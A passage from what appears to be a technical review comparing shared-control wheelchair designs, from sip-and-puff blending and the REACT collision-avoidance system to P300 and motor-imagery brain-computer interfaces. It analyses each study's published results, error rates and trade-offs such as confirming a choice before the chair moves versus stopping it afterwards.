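With the narrow setting, the chair passes the pillar on the right, as the user signalled, but with the wide one it passes on the left. The route changes when γ + σ² reaches about 0.78. The wider curve, meant to allow for a difficult interface, therefore gives the sip-and-puff driver less control over the route than the head-array driver has.

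In the real system, the goal point lies on the side the user signalled, which raises the planner's score for movements on that side. But the system uses the same command twice, once to place the goal and once in the coupling factor. Trautman criticises a related form of linear blending for this kind of double counting.

A bell curve also describes a misread breath poorly. It allows for a user who wants to turn a little more or less sharply than the interface can express, but confusing a soft puff with a hard one replaces one command with another. In the usual arrangement, a soft puff that registers as a hard one becomes "straight ahead", the command for which the model allows no uncertainty. The model also doesn't use earlier commands, so it can't detect that a sudden hard puff doesn't fit what the user was doing.

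### The simulator study

Ezeh and colleagues seated each participant on a stationary wheelchair that had a joystick, a head array and a sip-and-puff switch. Participants used these to drive a simulated chair along a corridor with several tight places, through an open area and then through a narrow doorway. They drove with each interface three times, once with no assistance, once with linear blending and once with the probabilistic method. Each drive took about five minutes, with up to ten minutes of practice beforehand. The order varied between participants.

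The researchers recruited 13 able-bodied people aged 23 to 30. The analysis covers only the ten who could complete the course with the sip-and-puff, so it leaves out the people who found that interface hardest. The table gives the mean number of collisions per drive, and the figure after the ± sign is presumably the standard deviation.

| Interface | No assistance | Linear blending | Probabilistic |
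|---|---|---|---|
| Head array | 8.55 ± 8.09 | 1.33 ± 0.71 | 2.20 ± 1.32 |
| Sip-and-puff | 29.00 ± 22.50 | 9.4 ± 14.06 | 5.36 ± 3.47 |

Both methods reduced collisions significantly on both interfaces. With the sip-and-puff, the probabilistic method had fewer collisions on average, but Ezeh and colleagues describe the two methods as similar overall and report no significant difference between them. The standard deviation for linear blending is larger than its mean, which suggests that a few very bad drives account for much of the difference in averages.

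The averages also don't all seem to come from one drive each by the same ten people. Ten whole numbers can't have a mean of 5.36, 8.55 or 1.33. The first two would fit eleven drives, and the third would fit nine.

With the head array, linear blending had slightly fewer collisions, and it was the only method that significantly shortened the route, from about 72 m to 65 m. Participants also liked it better and were more likely to agree that they quickly became skilful with it. With the sip-and-puff, they rated the probabilistic method as significantly more useful than no assistance, and rated linear blending in between. Neither method changed workload scores for any interface or significantly improved joystick driving. Ezeh and colleagues suggest that linear blending was easier to learn because it restricted the chair's movement less.

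In the simulator, the probabilistic chair still hit something about five times in five minutes with the sip-and-puff. The researchers blame the planner's map, whose squares were about as large as the gaps the chair had to fit through. The safety guarantee depends on how accurate the planner's sensing and mapping are.

Ezeh extended the comparison in a doctoral thesis with several experiments in which wheelchair users drove in simulation and in the real world. Ezeh concluded that the probabilistic method is safer than linear blending for difficult tasks and hard-to-use interfaces. This agrees with the simulator study, where the probabilistic method had the lower average only with the sip-and-puff.

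### REACT

Loke and colleagues presented REACT at a robotics conference in Sydney in July 2026. Most of them work at Northwestern University and the Shirley Ryan AbilityLab, a rehabilitation hospital in Chicago. One of the six researchers, Nicole Zaino, works for LUCI Mobility, which makes the commercial safety system that REACT builds on.

*Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), a paper on robot navigation, divides shared control into estimating the user's intent, planning and blending. REACT does not estimate intent, reduces planning to choosing a heading, and replaces blending with a rule for when to step in. Loke and colleagues argue that planning whole trajectories requires assumptions about the user's goals and the consistency of their control that may not hold across days, tasks or interfaces.

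LUCI is an accessory that fits sensors all around a powered wheelchair; the chair in the study had radar, ultrasonic sensors and depth cameras. LUCI treats each command as a direction and a strength. It divides the directions around the chair into eight zones and, ten times a second, calculates the strongest forward and turning commands that are safe in each. If the user's command exceeds the limit for its zone, LUCI reduces it, so the chair slows down or stops. LUCI does not steer the chair around the obstacle.

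REACT adds the steering. Forty times a second, it looks up the limit in the direction of the user's command and averages it with the previous nine, so that sensor noise doesn't make the chair jerk. REACT steps in only if the command exceeds this averaged limit and the limit has fallen below a threshold. Otherwise, it passes the command through unchanged, and LUCI slows the chair if necessary. The threshold rises with the chair's speed, so REACT steps in sooner when the chair is moving fast.

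If both answers are yes, REACT considers 21 headings, spaced 6 degrees apart in a 120-degree cone centred on the user's own. Each gets a score based on its safety limit λ, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the angle between it and the user's heading:

s = 1.25·λ − 50·|θ − θᵤ|, with the angle in radians.

The plus sign before the angle term in the paper would reward headings far from the user's. The text describes the opposite, so the sign is presumably a misprint.

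Suppose a user drives straight ahead with a strength of 80 and an obstacle has reduced the limit there to 10. The limit is 40 at 30 degrees to the left and 90 at 48 degrees to the right. Going straight scores 12.5, the left heading scores 50 − 26.2 = 23.8, and the right heading scores 112.5 − 41.9 = 70.6. REACT picks the right heading and keeps the user's strength of 80, which is below the limit of 90, so the chair swerves 48 degrees without slowing down.

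This is because the rule weighs a 30-degree detour the same as a 21-point difference on the safety scale, and the largest possible detour, 60 degrees, the same as a 42-point difference. Loke and colleagues acknowledge that giving safety this much weight can make the redirection aggressive. The rule always produces the same movement for the same command in the same surroundings.

### The four case studies

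Each participant was to attend five sessions in a hospital space where other patients were having physical therapy. The first session was for fitting and a baseline drive. In each of the next three, participants performed a set of driving tasks once with no assistance, once with LUCI, and once with LUCI and REACT together. In the last session, they tried tasks they chose themselves. Clinicians used the Wheelchair Skills Test to score performance on each task, and the researchers counted safety incidents, which were collisions, drop-offs that might tip the chair, and emergency stops by an experimenter who judged that continuing was dangerous.

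All four participants drove a powered wheelchair every day. Only three completed enough sessions for the overall comparison.

| Participant | Measure | No assistance | LUCI | LUCI and REACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sip-and-puff, man of 64, spinal cord injury | Safety incidents | 16 | 9 | 3 |
| | Trials without an incident | 72% | 83% | 92% |
| | Capacity score (of 100) | 84.0 | 88.9 | 96.0 |
| Joystick, man of 65, ALS | Safety incidents | 3 | 3 | 2 |
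| | Trials without an incident | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| | Capacity score (of 100) | 91.3 | 92.4 | 90.2 |
| Joystick, man of 29, cerebral palsy and impaired vision | Safety incidents | 33 | 4 | 7 |
| | Trials without an incident | 55% | 85% | 80% |
| | Capacity score (of 100) | 49.3 | 84.0 | 78.7 |

The sip-and-puff driver improved on every measure in the table with LUCI and again with REACT. This fits his interface, because a breath that is slightly late or steers slightly wrong normally needs another breath to correct it, while REACT can make small heading corrections itself. He also gave fewer separate commands with assistance in most task categories. In the last session, he chose to drive outdoors with REACT on, and encountered people, cars, grates and 5 cm cracks in the pavement.

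However, the researchers left out several tasks for him: avoiding a moving robot, driving in and out of a simulated van, and turning round inside it. He reversed only down a steep ramp, so the results don't show whether REACT helps with reversing, one of the difficulties he had named.

Practice may also have helped the assisted conditions, because everyone drove unassisted first and with REACT last on the first driving visit. The researchers varied the order on the other visits. The clinicians could probably tell when REACT was on, since it visibly changes the chair's direction. The driver rated his own performance 100 out of 100 with LUCI alone and 97.3 with REACT, whereas the clinicians scored him higher with REACT.

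The younger joystick driver did better with LUCI alone. Loke and colleagues suggest that the unexpected changes of heading disoriented him because of his impaired vision. In the last session, he preferred a less aggressive setting of REACT. He rated his performance and confidence highest with REACT, but thought he would drive this way less often in his own surroundings.

The head-array driver, a man of 54, completed only one driving visit because the study's wheelchair could not meet his seating needs. He gave fewer and longer commands with REACT only on slopes. He chose to drive up a van ramp, which his caregivers normally do for him, and said he was confident doing so only with assistance. His results don't appear in the safety or capacity figures, so the study provides almost no evidence on whether REACT prevents collisions for head-array drivers.

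Four people are too few for statistics, and only one of them used sip-and-puff. His incidents fell by 81%, and simulated collisions fell by 82% with the probabilistic method, but these figures aren't directly comparable because the two studies counted different events on different courses. Neither study tested the other's design, so it is not known which would work better for a given sip-and-puff driver.

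### Switching the help off

Some commands that look unsafe are deliberate. In Mobility Management (2021), the company behind LUCI lists users who push things open with the footplate, touch the dashboard when they get into a van or jam the chair against a surface for a safe transfer. LUCI stops the chair short in all these cases, so the company tells users to press the override button on the control panel, just above the joystick. Users can also press it when LUCI reacts to an obstacle that isn't there. In the same article, the company put this false-positive rate at about 4% for an experienced user.

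Overriding LUCI also switches off REACT. In the study, users could switch off REACT alone with a button on a tablet, which also showed the direction REACT was sending the chair. Users chose one of two modes for the button. With the manual toggle, REACT stays off until the user presses again. With opt-out, one press turns REACT off for 30 seconds, then it comes back on by itself.

Two drivers in the study had complete C4 injuries, which prevent people from reaching a button beside the joystick as joystick drivers usually can. Loke and colleagues therefore made it possible to connect both buttons to external switches, placed wherever the user can press them. LUCI supports this directly, and for REACT they used adaptive kits made for video games.

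This still requires the user to have a spare movement, because the four breaths and the head-array pads are already used for driving. Permobil also requires an emergency stop for latched sip-and-puff driving, so a user with both overrides would have to operate three switches with something other than breath. Assigning a breath pattern to the override would avoid the extra switch, but a misread breath could then switch off the protection when the user needs it.

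For users who can make only a few movements, opt-out has the advantage of taking one press, after which REACT turns back on by itself 30 seconds later. At 0.5 m/s the chair covers 15 m in that time, more than enough to get through a doorway. But parking beside a bed can take longer, and the user would then have to press again partway through. The toggle takes two presses however long the task lasts. Neither setting helps the user push a door open, because LUCI still limits the chair while REACT is off. To do that, the user must override LUCI, which also removes its protection against collisions and drop-offs.

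The override also lets the user keep driving after a sensor fails. LUCI stops the chair if it detects a fault in its own collision or drop-off protection, according to Mobility Management (2021). A user who has no working switch within reach has to wait for someone else to press the override.

### What REACT cannot do without a goal

REACT doesn't infer the user's destination, so it can't take over any part of the journey. The sip-and-puff driver has to command every turn, even when the way is clear. A chair that infers a destination, such as Sinyukov and Padır's, can drive the length of a corridor after a few selections.

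REACT also can't distinguish a gap the user wants to enter from one they want to avoid. Suppose that in the earlier example the obstacle ahead is instead a narrow doorway with a limit of 30, and an open corridor 48 degrees to the right has a limit of 90. The doorway scores 37.5 and the corridor 70.6, so if REACT is active, it turns the chair away from the door. Repeating the puff doesn't help, because the same command in the same place produces the same result. The user has to switch REACT off or approach from a better angle.

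This is a goal error, even though REACT has no set destination. The same error can happen when a person is in the way and the user wants to pass on the left but there is more room on the right. The error is small and ends when the user commands a left turn, which moves the cone of possible headings left.

REACT has no memory of the route and doesn't look beyond the limits around the chair, so it can't plan a way out of a dead end. In a narrow alcove, every heading in the cone may have a low limit, and the chair slows or stops. The user then has to reverse out, which is hard to do by sip-and-puff. The blending chair in the simulator would probably get stuck there too, since its planner aimed only 1 m ahead in the direction the user signalled.

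A system that blocks unsafe commands can also overrule a user who knows more than its sensors detect. Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, gives the example of a crowd waiting for a lift. The robot's operator hears the lift arriving, knows the crowd is about to clear, and tells the robot to go straight ahead. A linear blend with a collision safeguard steers to the edge of the hallway instead. Trautman's full method would keep a route through the crowd as an unlikely possibility and let the operator's command raise its probability. The example is a thought experiment. The planner that Ezeh and colleagues built doesn't predict how a crowd will move. A REACT user in the same position would have to wait for the crowd to clear or press the override.

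## Choosing a destination by P300 and stopping the chair when it is wrong

REACT leaves every turn to the user. At the other extreme, the user chooses a destination and the chair does all the driving. This suits P300, which is slow but fairly accurate, and lets the user rest during the trip. But if the interface misreads the choice, the chair heads for the wrong place from the start.

A Zaragoza research group's wheelchair waits for the user to confirm each choice of destination before it moves. A Singapore group's wheelchair leaves at once, and the user can stop it with a second, faster brain signal.

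### How the software reads a choice

Rebsamen, Guan and colleagues (2010), in *A Brain Controlled Wheelchair to Navigate in Familiar Environments*, show nine options in a three-by-three grid on a screen. The options flash one at a time, for 100 ms each with a 10 ms gap, so a round of nine takes just under a second.

After each flash, the software extracts the EEG recorded 100 to 500 ms later. A classifier trained on the same user's brain signals scores how much this segment looks like a P300. The P300 is only about 5 to 20 microvolts high, according to Mao and colleagues, and other brain activity easily hides it, so the software averages each option's last eight scores. It selects the option with the highest average if that average exceeds a threshold, and otherwise keeps flashing the options.

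The system has to average scores over several rounds of flashes because a single round often favors the wrong option. In the published data, flashes of the wanted option scored 1.23 standard deviations higher than the others for a typical participant. If the scores vary independently from round to round, the wanted option has the highest score in only about 44% of single rounds. Averaging eight rounds shrinks the random variation by a factor of √8, or 2.8, which raises that figure to about 96%.

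Selecting a destination after one round would give a higher information rate than selecting after eight, about 30 bits per minute against 21 by the formula for bits per selection. But the chair would then set off for the wrong place more than half the time.

Lowering the threshold also makes selection faster but less accurate. Rebsamen, Teo and colleagues (2007) measured this in five healthy people in *Controlling a Wheelchair Indoors Using Thought*. At a setting that kept wrong selections to 2.5%, a choice took about 20 seconds. They accepted this delay, comparing it to waiting for a lift or a green light, but would have chosen a faster setting for a typing program, where the user can backspace.

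A low threshold also lets the software make a selection by mistake while the user is reading or resting. Even with the threshold tuned for each person, the 2010 chair would have left for a random destination about every 85 seconds when the user wasn't attending to the screen. The group therefore added a lock that the user turns on by selecting the lock button twice and turns off with a sequence of three selections. They estimated that accidental unlocking would happen once in 20 hours.

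### Confirming a point on the floor

The Zaragoza chair, described in *A Noninvasive Brain-Actuated Wheelchair Based on a P300 Neurophysiological Protocol* (Iturrate, Antelis and colleagues, 2009), works in places it has never been because its laser scanner maps the surroundings as it moves. The screen shows a simplified view of the room from the user's eye level, with 15 points marked on the floor at 2, 4 and 8 m in each of five directions. Walls in the picture hide the points that the chair cannot reach. Two other options turn the chair 90 degrees left or right, and another confirms a choice.

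The display has 20 options, including the remaining buttons. The software flashes whole rows and columns, which takes nine flashes per round instead of the 20 needed to flash each option separately. The user's choice is where the row and column with the strongest responses cross.

The chair moves only after the user has chosen a point and then selected the validation button through the same flashing display. If the software has picked the wrong point, the user chooses again and the new choice replaces the old one. The chair sets off for the wrong point only if the software misreads the destination and then misreads the next selection as validation. Iturrate and colleagues put the probability of this below 0.3%, and it never happened in their tests.

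Five healthy male students, all aged 22, tested the chair after practising in a simulator. Each drove two courses twice, a slalom between obstacles and an open corridor, and all five finished every drive. The chair made 188 trips between chosen points, covering 550 m in total without a collision. The software identified more than 92% of selections correctly on average, and the worst result was 81%. About a fifth of the errors did no harm because the user decided the wrong point would do just as well. In a corridor, several points ahead may serve the same purpose.

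Choosing was the slow part. Rebsamen and colleagues, who compared published chairs in 2010, report that the corridor drive took nine decisions and an average of 659 seconds, 439 of which the user spent concentrating on the display. That is about 49 seconds of concentration per decision, or roughly 25 seconds each for choosing and validating.

Once the chair starts, the flashing stops until it arrives, so the user can't interrupt a trip. The display has a stop button, but this version of the chair did not use it. The average trip was only 2.9 m, or about 18 seconds at the chair's average speed. A trip to a point 8 m away would take about 45 seconds, even if the user changed their mind on the way. Confirmation protects against a misread choice, but it can't help a user who confirms the wrong point or sees a reason to stop after leaving.

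### Leaving at once, with a separate signal for stopping

The Singapore chair follows paths that a helper has set up in advance. In the 2007 version, the helper pushes the chair along each route while its computer records it. Wheel sensors and a scanner that reads bar codes at places such as doorways track the chair's position. The screen lists only the destinations with a path from where the chair is. When the chair reaches a lift, the screen lists the floors instead.

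Rebsamen and colleagues argued in 2010 that autonomous robots were not yet safe enough to carry a person who can't press an emergency stop quickly. Their chair follows fixed paths, which also make its movement predictable and allow cheap sensors. But the chair can go only where someone has laid a path, and a helper has to change the paths when the furniture moves.

Five healthy men aged 22 to 36 tried the 2010 chair in a five-floor part of the laboratory building, with an experimenter working the lift. Each man made 30 selections to travel between ten pairs of places on different floors. A selection took about 15 seconds, and none of the 150 was wrong. That is few enough selections that the true error rate could still be as high as 2%. Because nobody was sent to the wrong place, the test did not show how well a user recovers from a wrong choice.

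If the chair set off for the wrong destination, stopping it through the destination menu would take 15 seconds, and at 0.5 m/s it would travel 7.5 m in that time. While the chair is moving, the software therefore replaces the menu with a display on which only the stop button works. The other eight buttons still flash so that the stop button's flash stays rare.

When the user isn't looking at the screen, a random high score is equally likely on any of the nine buttons, so making eight of them inactive removes eight-ninths of the false selections. The designers could then speed up the reading by lowering the threshold and averaging over three rounds instead of eight.

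They also tried a stop signal based on motor imagery, with two people who had already learned to move a cursor this way. The table gives the average response times, which include the delay when the software misses a response, and the distance the chair covers in that time at 0.5 m/s.

| Signal | People tested | Time to respond | Distance covered | False stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary nine-way choice | 5 | 15 s | 7.5 m | (not used for stopping) |
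| Fast P300 stop | 5 | 6.0 s | 3.0 m | 1.2 per minute |
| Motor-imagery stop | 2 | 4.9 s | 2.5 m | None |

The 2010 paper gives 1.5 m as the distance covered in 5 seconds, but at 0.5 m/s the chair would travel 2.5 m. The response times were measured from a cue that told the person to stop, so they leave out the time a user needs to notice a mistake. The group reported no significant difference between response times in a stationary chair and in one driving in a circle.

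Since 3 m is too far to travel towards an obstacle, a proximity sensor stops the chair on its own when something is within 50 cm. The user then gets the menu back and can carry on if the way has cleared, or choose another route or destination.

### What false stops cost

The fast P300 signal stops the chair by mistake about once every 50 seconds, and the user then has to choose the destination again. Rebsamen and colleagues simulated a 50 m trip, which takes 100 seconds of driving. With no false stops, the trip took 112 seconds, including the choice of destination. With the fast P300 stop, it took 128 seconds and included 1.2 false stops on average.

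False stops probably add more time than the simulation showed. It turned each person's false-stop rate into a fixed interval between stops, so the second stop often fell after the chair had arrived. If false stops come at random at 1.2 per minute, there would be two on average in 100 seconds of driving, adding about 24 seconds.

To deal with false stops, the 2007 version continued driving unless the user selected the stop button twice. Its fast signal took just under 6 seconds, with up to six false alarms per 100 seconds. If the chair keeps moving while it waits for the second selection, a genuine stop takes up to 12 seconds and 6 m. A motor-imagery stop avoids this choice between false alarms and delay, but only for users who have completed the training.

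Rebsamen and colleagues compared their chair with earlier ones by adding the total trip time to the time spent concentrating and dividing the sum by the shortest possible driving time. Their chair scored 1.26 without false stops and 1.56 with them. The Zaragoza chair scored 17.1 in the corridor and 43.6 on the slalom. But Rebsamen's figures come from simulated trips along empty paths, while the Zaragoza figures come from people driving real courses. The scores also appear to assume a speed of 0.5 m/s for both chairs, although the Zaragoza chair was limited to 0.3 m/s.

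### Confirming first or stopping afterwards

Suppose that a P300 choice takes s seconds and comes out right with probability q. When the user has to confirm with a second P300 choice, as in the Zaragoza chair, getting the right destination onto the screen takes s/q seconds on average. Validating it takes another s. With probability 1 − q, the software misreads the validation as a different choice, and the user starts again. The expected time before the chair leaves for the right place is therefore C = s/q + s + (1 − q)C, which gives

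C = s(1 + q)/q².

If the chair leaves at once, each wrong departure costs L seconds for noticing, stopping and driving back, and then the user chooses again. By the same reasoning as for the undo cost, the expected time spent on choosing and on mistakes is

A = [s + (1 − q)L]/q.

Confirming is quicker when C is less than A, which simplifies to

q(1 − q) · L > s.

If each P300 choice is correct with probability q, a second choice saves time only when a wrong departure wastes more than 1/(q(1 − q)) times as long as a choice takes. That multiple is at least four, so at 15 seconds per choice a wrong departure must waste more than a minute. At 90% accuracy, it must waste more than about 167 seconds.

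With the Singapore figures, a user who notices the mistake after one second and stops the chair six seconds later loses 14 seconds, including the drive back. A user who notices only after 30 seconds loses 72. The table gives the expected time in seconds, with s = 15, for these two cases, for confirmation by a second P300 choice, and for a quicker confirmation that takes 6 seconds and never fails.

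| Selection accuracy | Confirm by a second P300 choice | Confirm by a 6-second signal | Leave at once, mistake costs 14 s | Leave at once, mistake costs 72 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 32 | 22 | 17 | 20 |
| 90% | 35 | 23 | 18 | 25 |
| 80% | 42 | 26 | 22 | 37 |
| 70% | 52 | 30 | 27 | 52 |

If users notice mistakes early, setting off without confirmation is quicker at every accuracy in the table. If they notice late, confirming with a second P300 choice starts to save time when accuracy falls to about 70%, and confirming with the 6-second signal saves time below about 92%. The benefit of confirming therefore depends as much on how soon the user can recognise a wrong route as on the interface's accuracy.

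False stops reduce the time saved by leaving at once. Adding the 16 seconds from the simulated 50 m trip to the 17 seconds in the table gives 33 seconds at 95% accuracy, about the same as confirming by a second P300 choice. Leaving at once keeps its advantage if the stop signal gives no false alarms. A chair that asks for confirmation may still need a stop signal for other reasons, and its users would then lose time to false stops too.

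These choice times come from work published between 2007 and 2010. If a wheelchair could read a choice in 3 seconds with the 85.2% accuracy of Kim and Kim's household interface, confirming it with a second choice would save time whenever a wrong departure wasted more than about 24 seconds. Faster but less accurate reading therefore makes confirmation more worthwhile, because asking again takes little time.

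### Choosing by touch and choosing objects

Both chairs use a screen, so the user has to look away from the route to make a choice. The virtual wheelchair that uses touch in place of flashes avoids this. The user selects a direction rather than a destination, and each selection moves the chair 1 m or turns it 45 degrees. A misread command is easy to undo with the opposite command, but the test course took at least 16 selections. The four points of touch are too few for a list of destinations. They would be enough for Sinyukov and Padır's four-region map, but the user would still need to see the map.

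Tang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards BCI-actuated smart wheelchair system*, described a later chair that offers objects as destinations. They criticised both earlier designs because fixed destinations need recalibrating when the surroundings change and can't include people, while a grid of floor points may take several choices to reach the thing the user wants. Their chair has a camera and image-recognition software that finds ten kinds of object, including people, beds, doors, cups and light switches. The user picks one of the detected objects by P300, and the chair drives to it at up to 0.4 m/s. Because the software keeps tracking the object, the chair can follow a person who is walking away.

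Four healthy people and three patients, one with a cerebral infarction, one with a spinal injury and one with a stroke, tested the chair. They approached a walking man to talk to him, went through a door into another room, and had the chair's robotic arm pick up a bottle of water so that they could drink. All seven completed the tasks.

The type of object selected also determines what the chair does. It stops 80 cm from a person, a chair or a sofa, on the assumption that the user wants to talk to someone there. It stops 20 cm from a desk, drives through an open door, and brings a cup to the user's mouth. This saves further selections, but it adds a goal error that confirming the object would not catch. A user who picks an open door to wait beside it will be driven through it, even though the interface read the choice correctly.

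## Steering by imagined movement with help from the chair's sensors

Unlike P300, motor imagery lets the user send a command at any moment while watching the route, but the command is usually just a direction, and it is often wrong. José Millán and his colleagues have spent about fifteen years developing chairs that use obstacle sensors to compensate. Few others have tested motor imagery on a moving chair. In *Motor-Imagery EEG-Based BCIs in Wheelchair Movement and Control*, Palumbo, Gramigna and colleagues (2021) found 16 studies since 2010 in which people drove a real or prototype wheelchair by motor imagery alone.

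### Multiplying the decoder by the surroundings

*Context-Based Filtering for Assisted Brain-Actuated Wheelchair Driving* (Vanacker, Millán and colleagues, 2007) describes tests of a system with two volunteers. The system's decoder, the program that turns EEG into commands, produced probabilities for left, forward and right twice a second. On the first day, the most probable command matched what the volunteer wanted 57% of the time for one and 47% for the other, compared with 33% for guessing.

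To improve on this, the group added a filter based on a laser scanner, which measures the distance to the nearest object at every degree of a half circle. Where neighbouring readings all exceed a threshold, the software calculates the width of the gap,

O = √(s₁² + s₂² − 2·s₁·s₂·cos(t₂ − t₁)),

where s₁ and s₂ are the distances to its two edges and t₁ and t₂ their angles. Two edges 3 m away and 20 degrees apart, for example, leave a gap of 1.04 m. If the gap is wider than the chair plus a safety margin, it counts as an opening.

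The software converts the openings into a probability for each command, on the assumption that the user always wants to move smoothly forward without stopping or going back. At a junction with openings ahead and to the left and a wall on the right, forward and left get 0.5 each and right gets 0. When the chair has turned 45 degrees to the left and faces the corner between the two openings, forward gets 0 and the two turns get 0.5 each. The combination rule is

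P(C) = P_EEG(C) · P_env(C),

where P_EEG is the decoder's probability for command C and P_env is the probability based on the surroundings. The chair carries out the command with the highest product.

The table works through two cases. In the first, the chair has a wall on its left and openings ahead and to the right. The user wants to go forward, but the decoder strongly favours left. In the second, the user is facing the wrong way in a corridor and wants to turn round to the left. The probabilities for the decoder and the corridor are illustrative.

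| Case | Command | Decoder | Surroundings | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall on the left, user wants forward | Left | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| | Forward | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.075 |
| | Right | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.025 |
| Corridor, user wants to turn round | Left | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| | Forward | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.063 |
| | Right | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.0015 |

In the first case the filter corrects a command error, and the chair goes forward. Averaging the two probabilities would have wrongly favored left, with 0.40 against 0.325 for forward. Vanacker and colleagues multiplied the probabilities instead because their decoder sometimes gave a high probability to the wrong command.

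In the second case the decoder is right and the filter overrules it, so the chair carries on the wrong way. The chair would turn left only if the decoder rated left more than 18 times as probable as forward. The rule treats each half-second reading separately, so the evidence for left does not accumulate when the user thinks "left" again. The filter overruled one volunteer this way in the tests. He had learned to turn round in a corridor with the filter off. The researchers then switched it on without telling him, and it removed many of his steering commands when he tried the turn again.

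Both volunteers were able-bodied and new to BCIs, and they drove a simulated chair. From the second day they steered to a set goal, with the filter on in some sessions and off in others.

| Day | Volunteer 1: reached goal within 4 minutes, filter off | Filter on | Volunteer 2: time to goal, filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 80% | 164 s | 138 s |
| 3 | 67% | 86% | 145 s | 116 s |
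| 4 | 60% | 80% | 146 s | 127 s |
| 5 | 100% | 60% | 126 s | 84 s |

The percentages for the fifth day fit five sessions of each kind, so the filter's apparent harm to the first volunteer rests on two failed sessions. But the individual commands follow the same pattern. The filter raised the share of correct movements on days when the decoder did badly, and could lower it on the best days. Vanacker and colleagues suggest reducing the filter's influence as the user improves, and adding a record of how reliably each user produces each command, similar to the personal models in the breath-correction software.

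### Forward unless the user signals a turn

In the 2007 chair, forward was a command like the others. A turn lasted one second and the forward speed lasted ten seconds, so the chair eventually stopped if it received no more commands. At its top speed of 1 m/s, it could travel 10 m before stopping. To rest, the volunteers called out "stop", and an operator's system paused the decoder while the chair continued on its course. Someone who cannot speak would need another way to pause the decoder.

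Imagining a movement continuously to drive forward is tiring. Fernández-Rodríguez, Velasco-Álvarez and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Switch and Continuous Navigation Paradigms to Command a Brain-Controlled Wheelchair*, note that earlier studies found it hard to sustain the imagery for long. They tried brief imagery as a switch to start or stop moving, which amounts to latch control by EEG. In *Self-Paced (Asynchronous) BCI Control of a Wheelchair in Virtual Environments* (Leeb, Friedman and colleagues, 2007), a tetraplegic man used imagery to move rather than to stop. He travelled along a virtual street by imagining movements of his paralysed feet, and had to stop at each character he met.

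Carlson and Millán (2013), in *Brain–Controlled Wheelchairs*, removed the forward command. The user imagines moving the left hand, the right hand or both feet, and the researchers keep the two movements the decoder separates best, one for "turn left" and the other for "turn right". To reduce accidental turns, the decoder discards uncertain readings and adds up the rest until there is enough evidence for a command. If no command comes, the chair drives forward and steers around obstacles.

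Ten sonar sensors cover the area up to 50 cm from the chair, and two webcams cover 0.5 to 3 m. The camera software treats the large region at the bottom of the picture as the floor and marks anything of a different colour as an obstacle, so a patterned rug might divert the chair. The chair turns right for an obstacle at the front left and left for one at the front right. It does not turn for an obstacle straight ahead, which leaves the choice of direction to the user.

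The chair therefore goes forward whenever the decoder detects neither left nor right, whether the user wants to go straight, is resting, or is trying to signal a turn that the decoder cannot read. Sip-and-puff drivers face the same problem with a latched chair, but they can stop it with a breath. A user with only left and right has no stop command.

Sending no command also takes effort. When a person imagines no movement, a two-way decoder should stay between its two answers, but *Learning to control a BMI-driven wheelchair for people with severe tetraplegia* (Tonin, Perdikis and colleagues, 2022) reports that for most users it drifts to one extreme or the other. To keep the chair going straight, users have to balance the two imagined movements against each other. Carlson and Millán introduced the forward default to reduce the workload. It removes the need for constant commands, but Tonin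 and colleagues still list this balancing among the main limitations of their own chair.

Four healthy people drove Carlson and Millán's chair, and the experienced ones did about as well as under manual control. Carlson and Millán also report better overall performance than the P300 chairs, but they took the P300 results from other groups' publications, which used different buildings and chairs.

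### Reversing a wrong turn

The chairs considered here have no cancel command either, so the user undoes a left turn by commanding a right turn. The same group has worked on error signals in the EEG, which might provide a cancel command. In another design, the robot proposes a turn and the user can only reject it.

In Tonin and colleagues' chair, which uses the same two commands, each command places a virtual target 1 m away, 45 degrees to the left or right of the current direction of travel, and the chair steers towards it. A new command immediately replaces the old target. If the chair has turned the full 45 degrees to the left, a right command returns it to its original heading, but to one side of its original path. If it has turned only 20 degrees, the same command leaves it pointing 25 degrees to the right of that heading. A quick correction therefore overshoots, and the user cannot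 command a smaller turn.

The correction can itself go wrong, and this costs more than a failed attempt to stop. A stop command that fails leaves the user where they were, whereas a "right" misread as "left" turns the chair another 45 degrees the wrong way. Let p be the probability that a command comes out correctly, and N the expected number of commands needed to cancel one unwanted turn. One command is always needed. With probability 1 − p it adds a second unwanted turn, and cancelling two takes 2N. So N = 1 + (1 − p)·2N, which gives

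N = 1/(2p − 1).

N, the average number of commands needed to make one net correct command, is 1.1 at 95% accuracy, 2.1 at 74%, and 3.1 at 66%. At 50%, no number of commands is enough on average. Obstacle avoidance improves on these figures in a corridor, because it steers a badly aimed chair away from the walls and back into line.

### Three men who trained for months

Tonin and colleagues taught three men with spinal cord injuries, all wheelchair users, to drive a powered wheelchair with a BCI. The first had no movement below the neck and used a ventilator, while the others could lift their arms and move their fingers slightly. All three learned to imagine moving both hands to turn one way and both feet to turn the other.

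In training, the men sat in the wheelchair and watched an on-screen steering wheel that turned as the decoder interpreted their imagined movements. An arrow showed which way to turn the wheel, and they had up to 20 seconds to do it. When they succeeded, the chair rotated 45 degrees on the spot. The researchers updated each man's decoder only occasionally, so that he wouldn't have to keep relearning how it responded.

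Several days or more after the training, the men drove through a 15 by 7 m hospital room with beds, chairs and rehabilitation equipment. They had to pass four waypoints, going through a narrow gap, round in a U-turn at the far end, back through the gap, and right towards a doorway. They completed 10, 5 and 6 runs respectively.

| | First man, 26 | Second man, 59 | Third man, 56 |
|---|---|---|---|
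| Level of injury | C3, complete | C5/C6 | C5 |
| Study period | 5 months, 29 sessions | 3 months, 11 sessions | 2 months, 11 sessions |
| Decoding accuracy, first session | 45% | 55% | 43% |
| Decoding accuracy, last session | 95% | 66% | 74% |
| Time to deliver a command at the end | 2.8–3.4 s | 4.9–8.7 s | 0.7–2.3 s |
| Waypoints reached, average | 95% | 45% | 73% |
| U-turn completed | 100% | 20% | 67% |
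| Doorway turn completed | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Driving time with no command | 47% | 83% | 42% |

The first and third men started below 50% because trials that ran out of time counted as failures. The first man's five months include a break of two months in hospital and another of three weeks. The researchers required 70% accuracy before moving on to driving, and the second man's last figure is below that. A few of the driving figures are inconsistent. The study gives the second man's success at the third waypoint as 75% in one place and 60% in another, and only 60% is possible with five runs.

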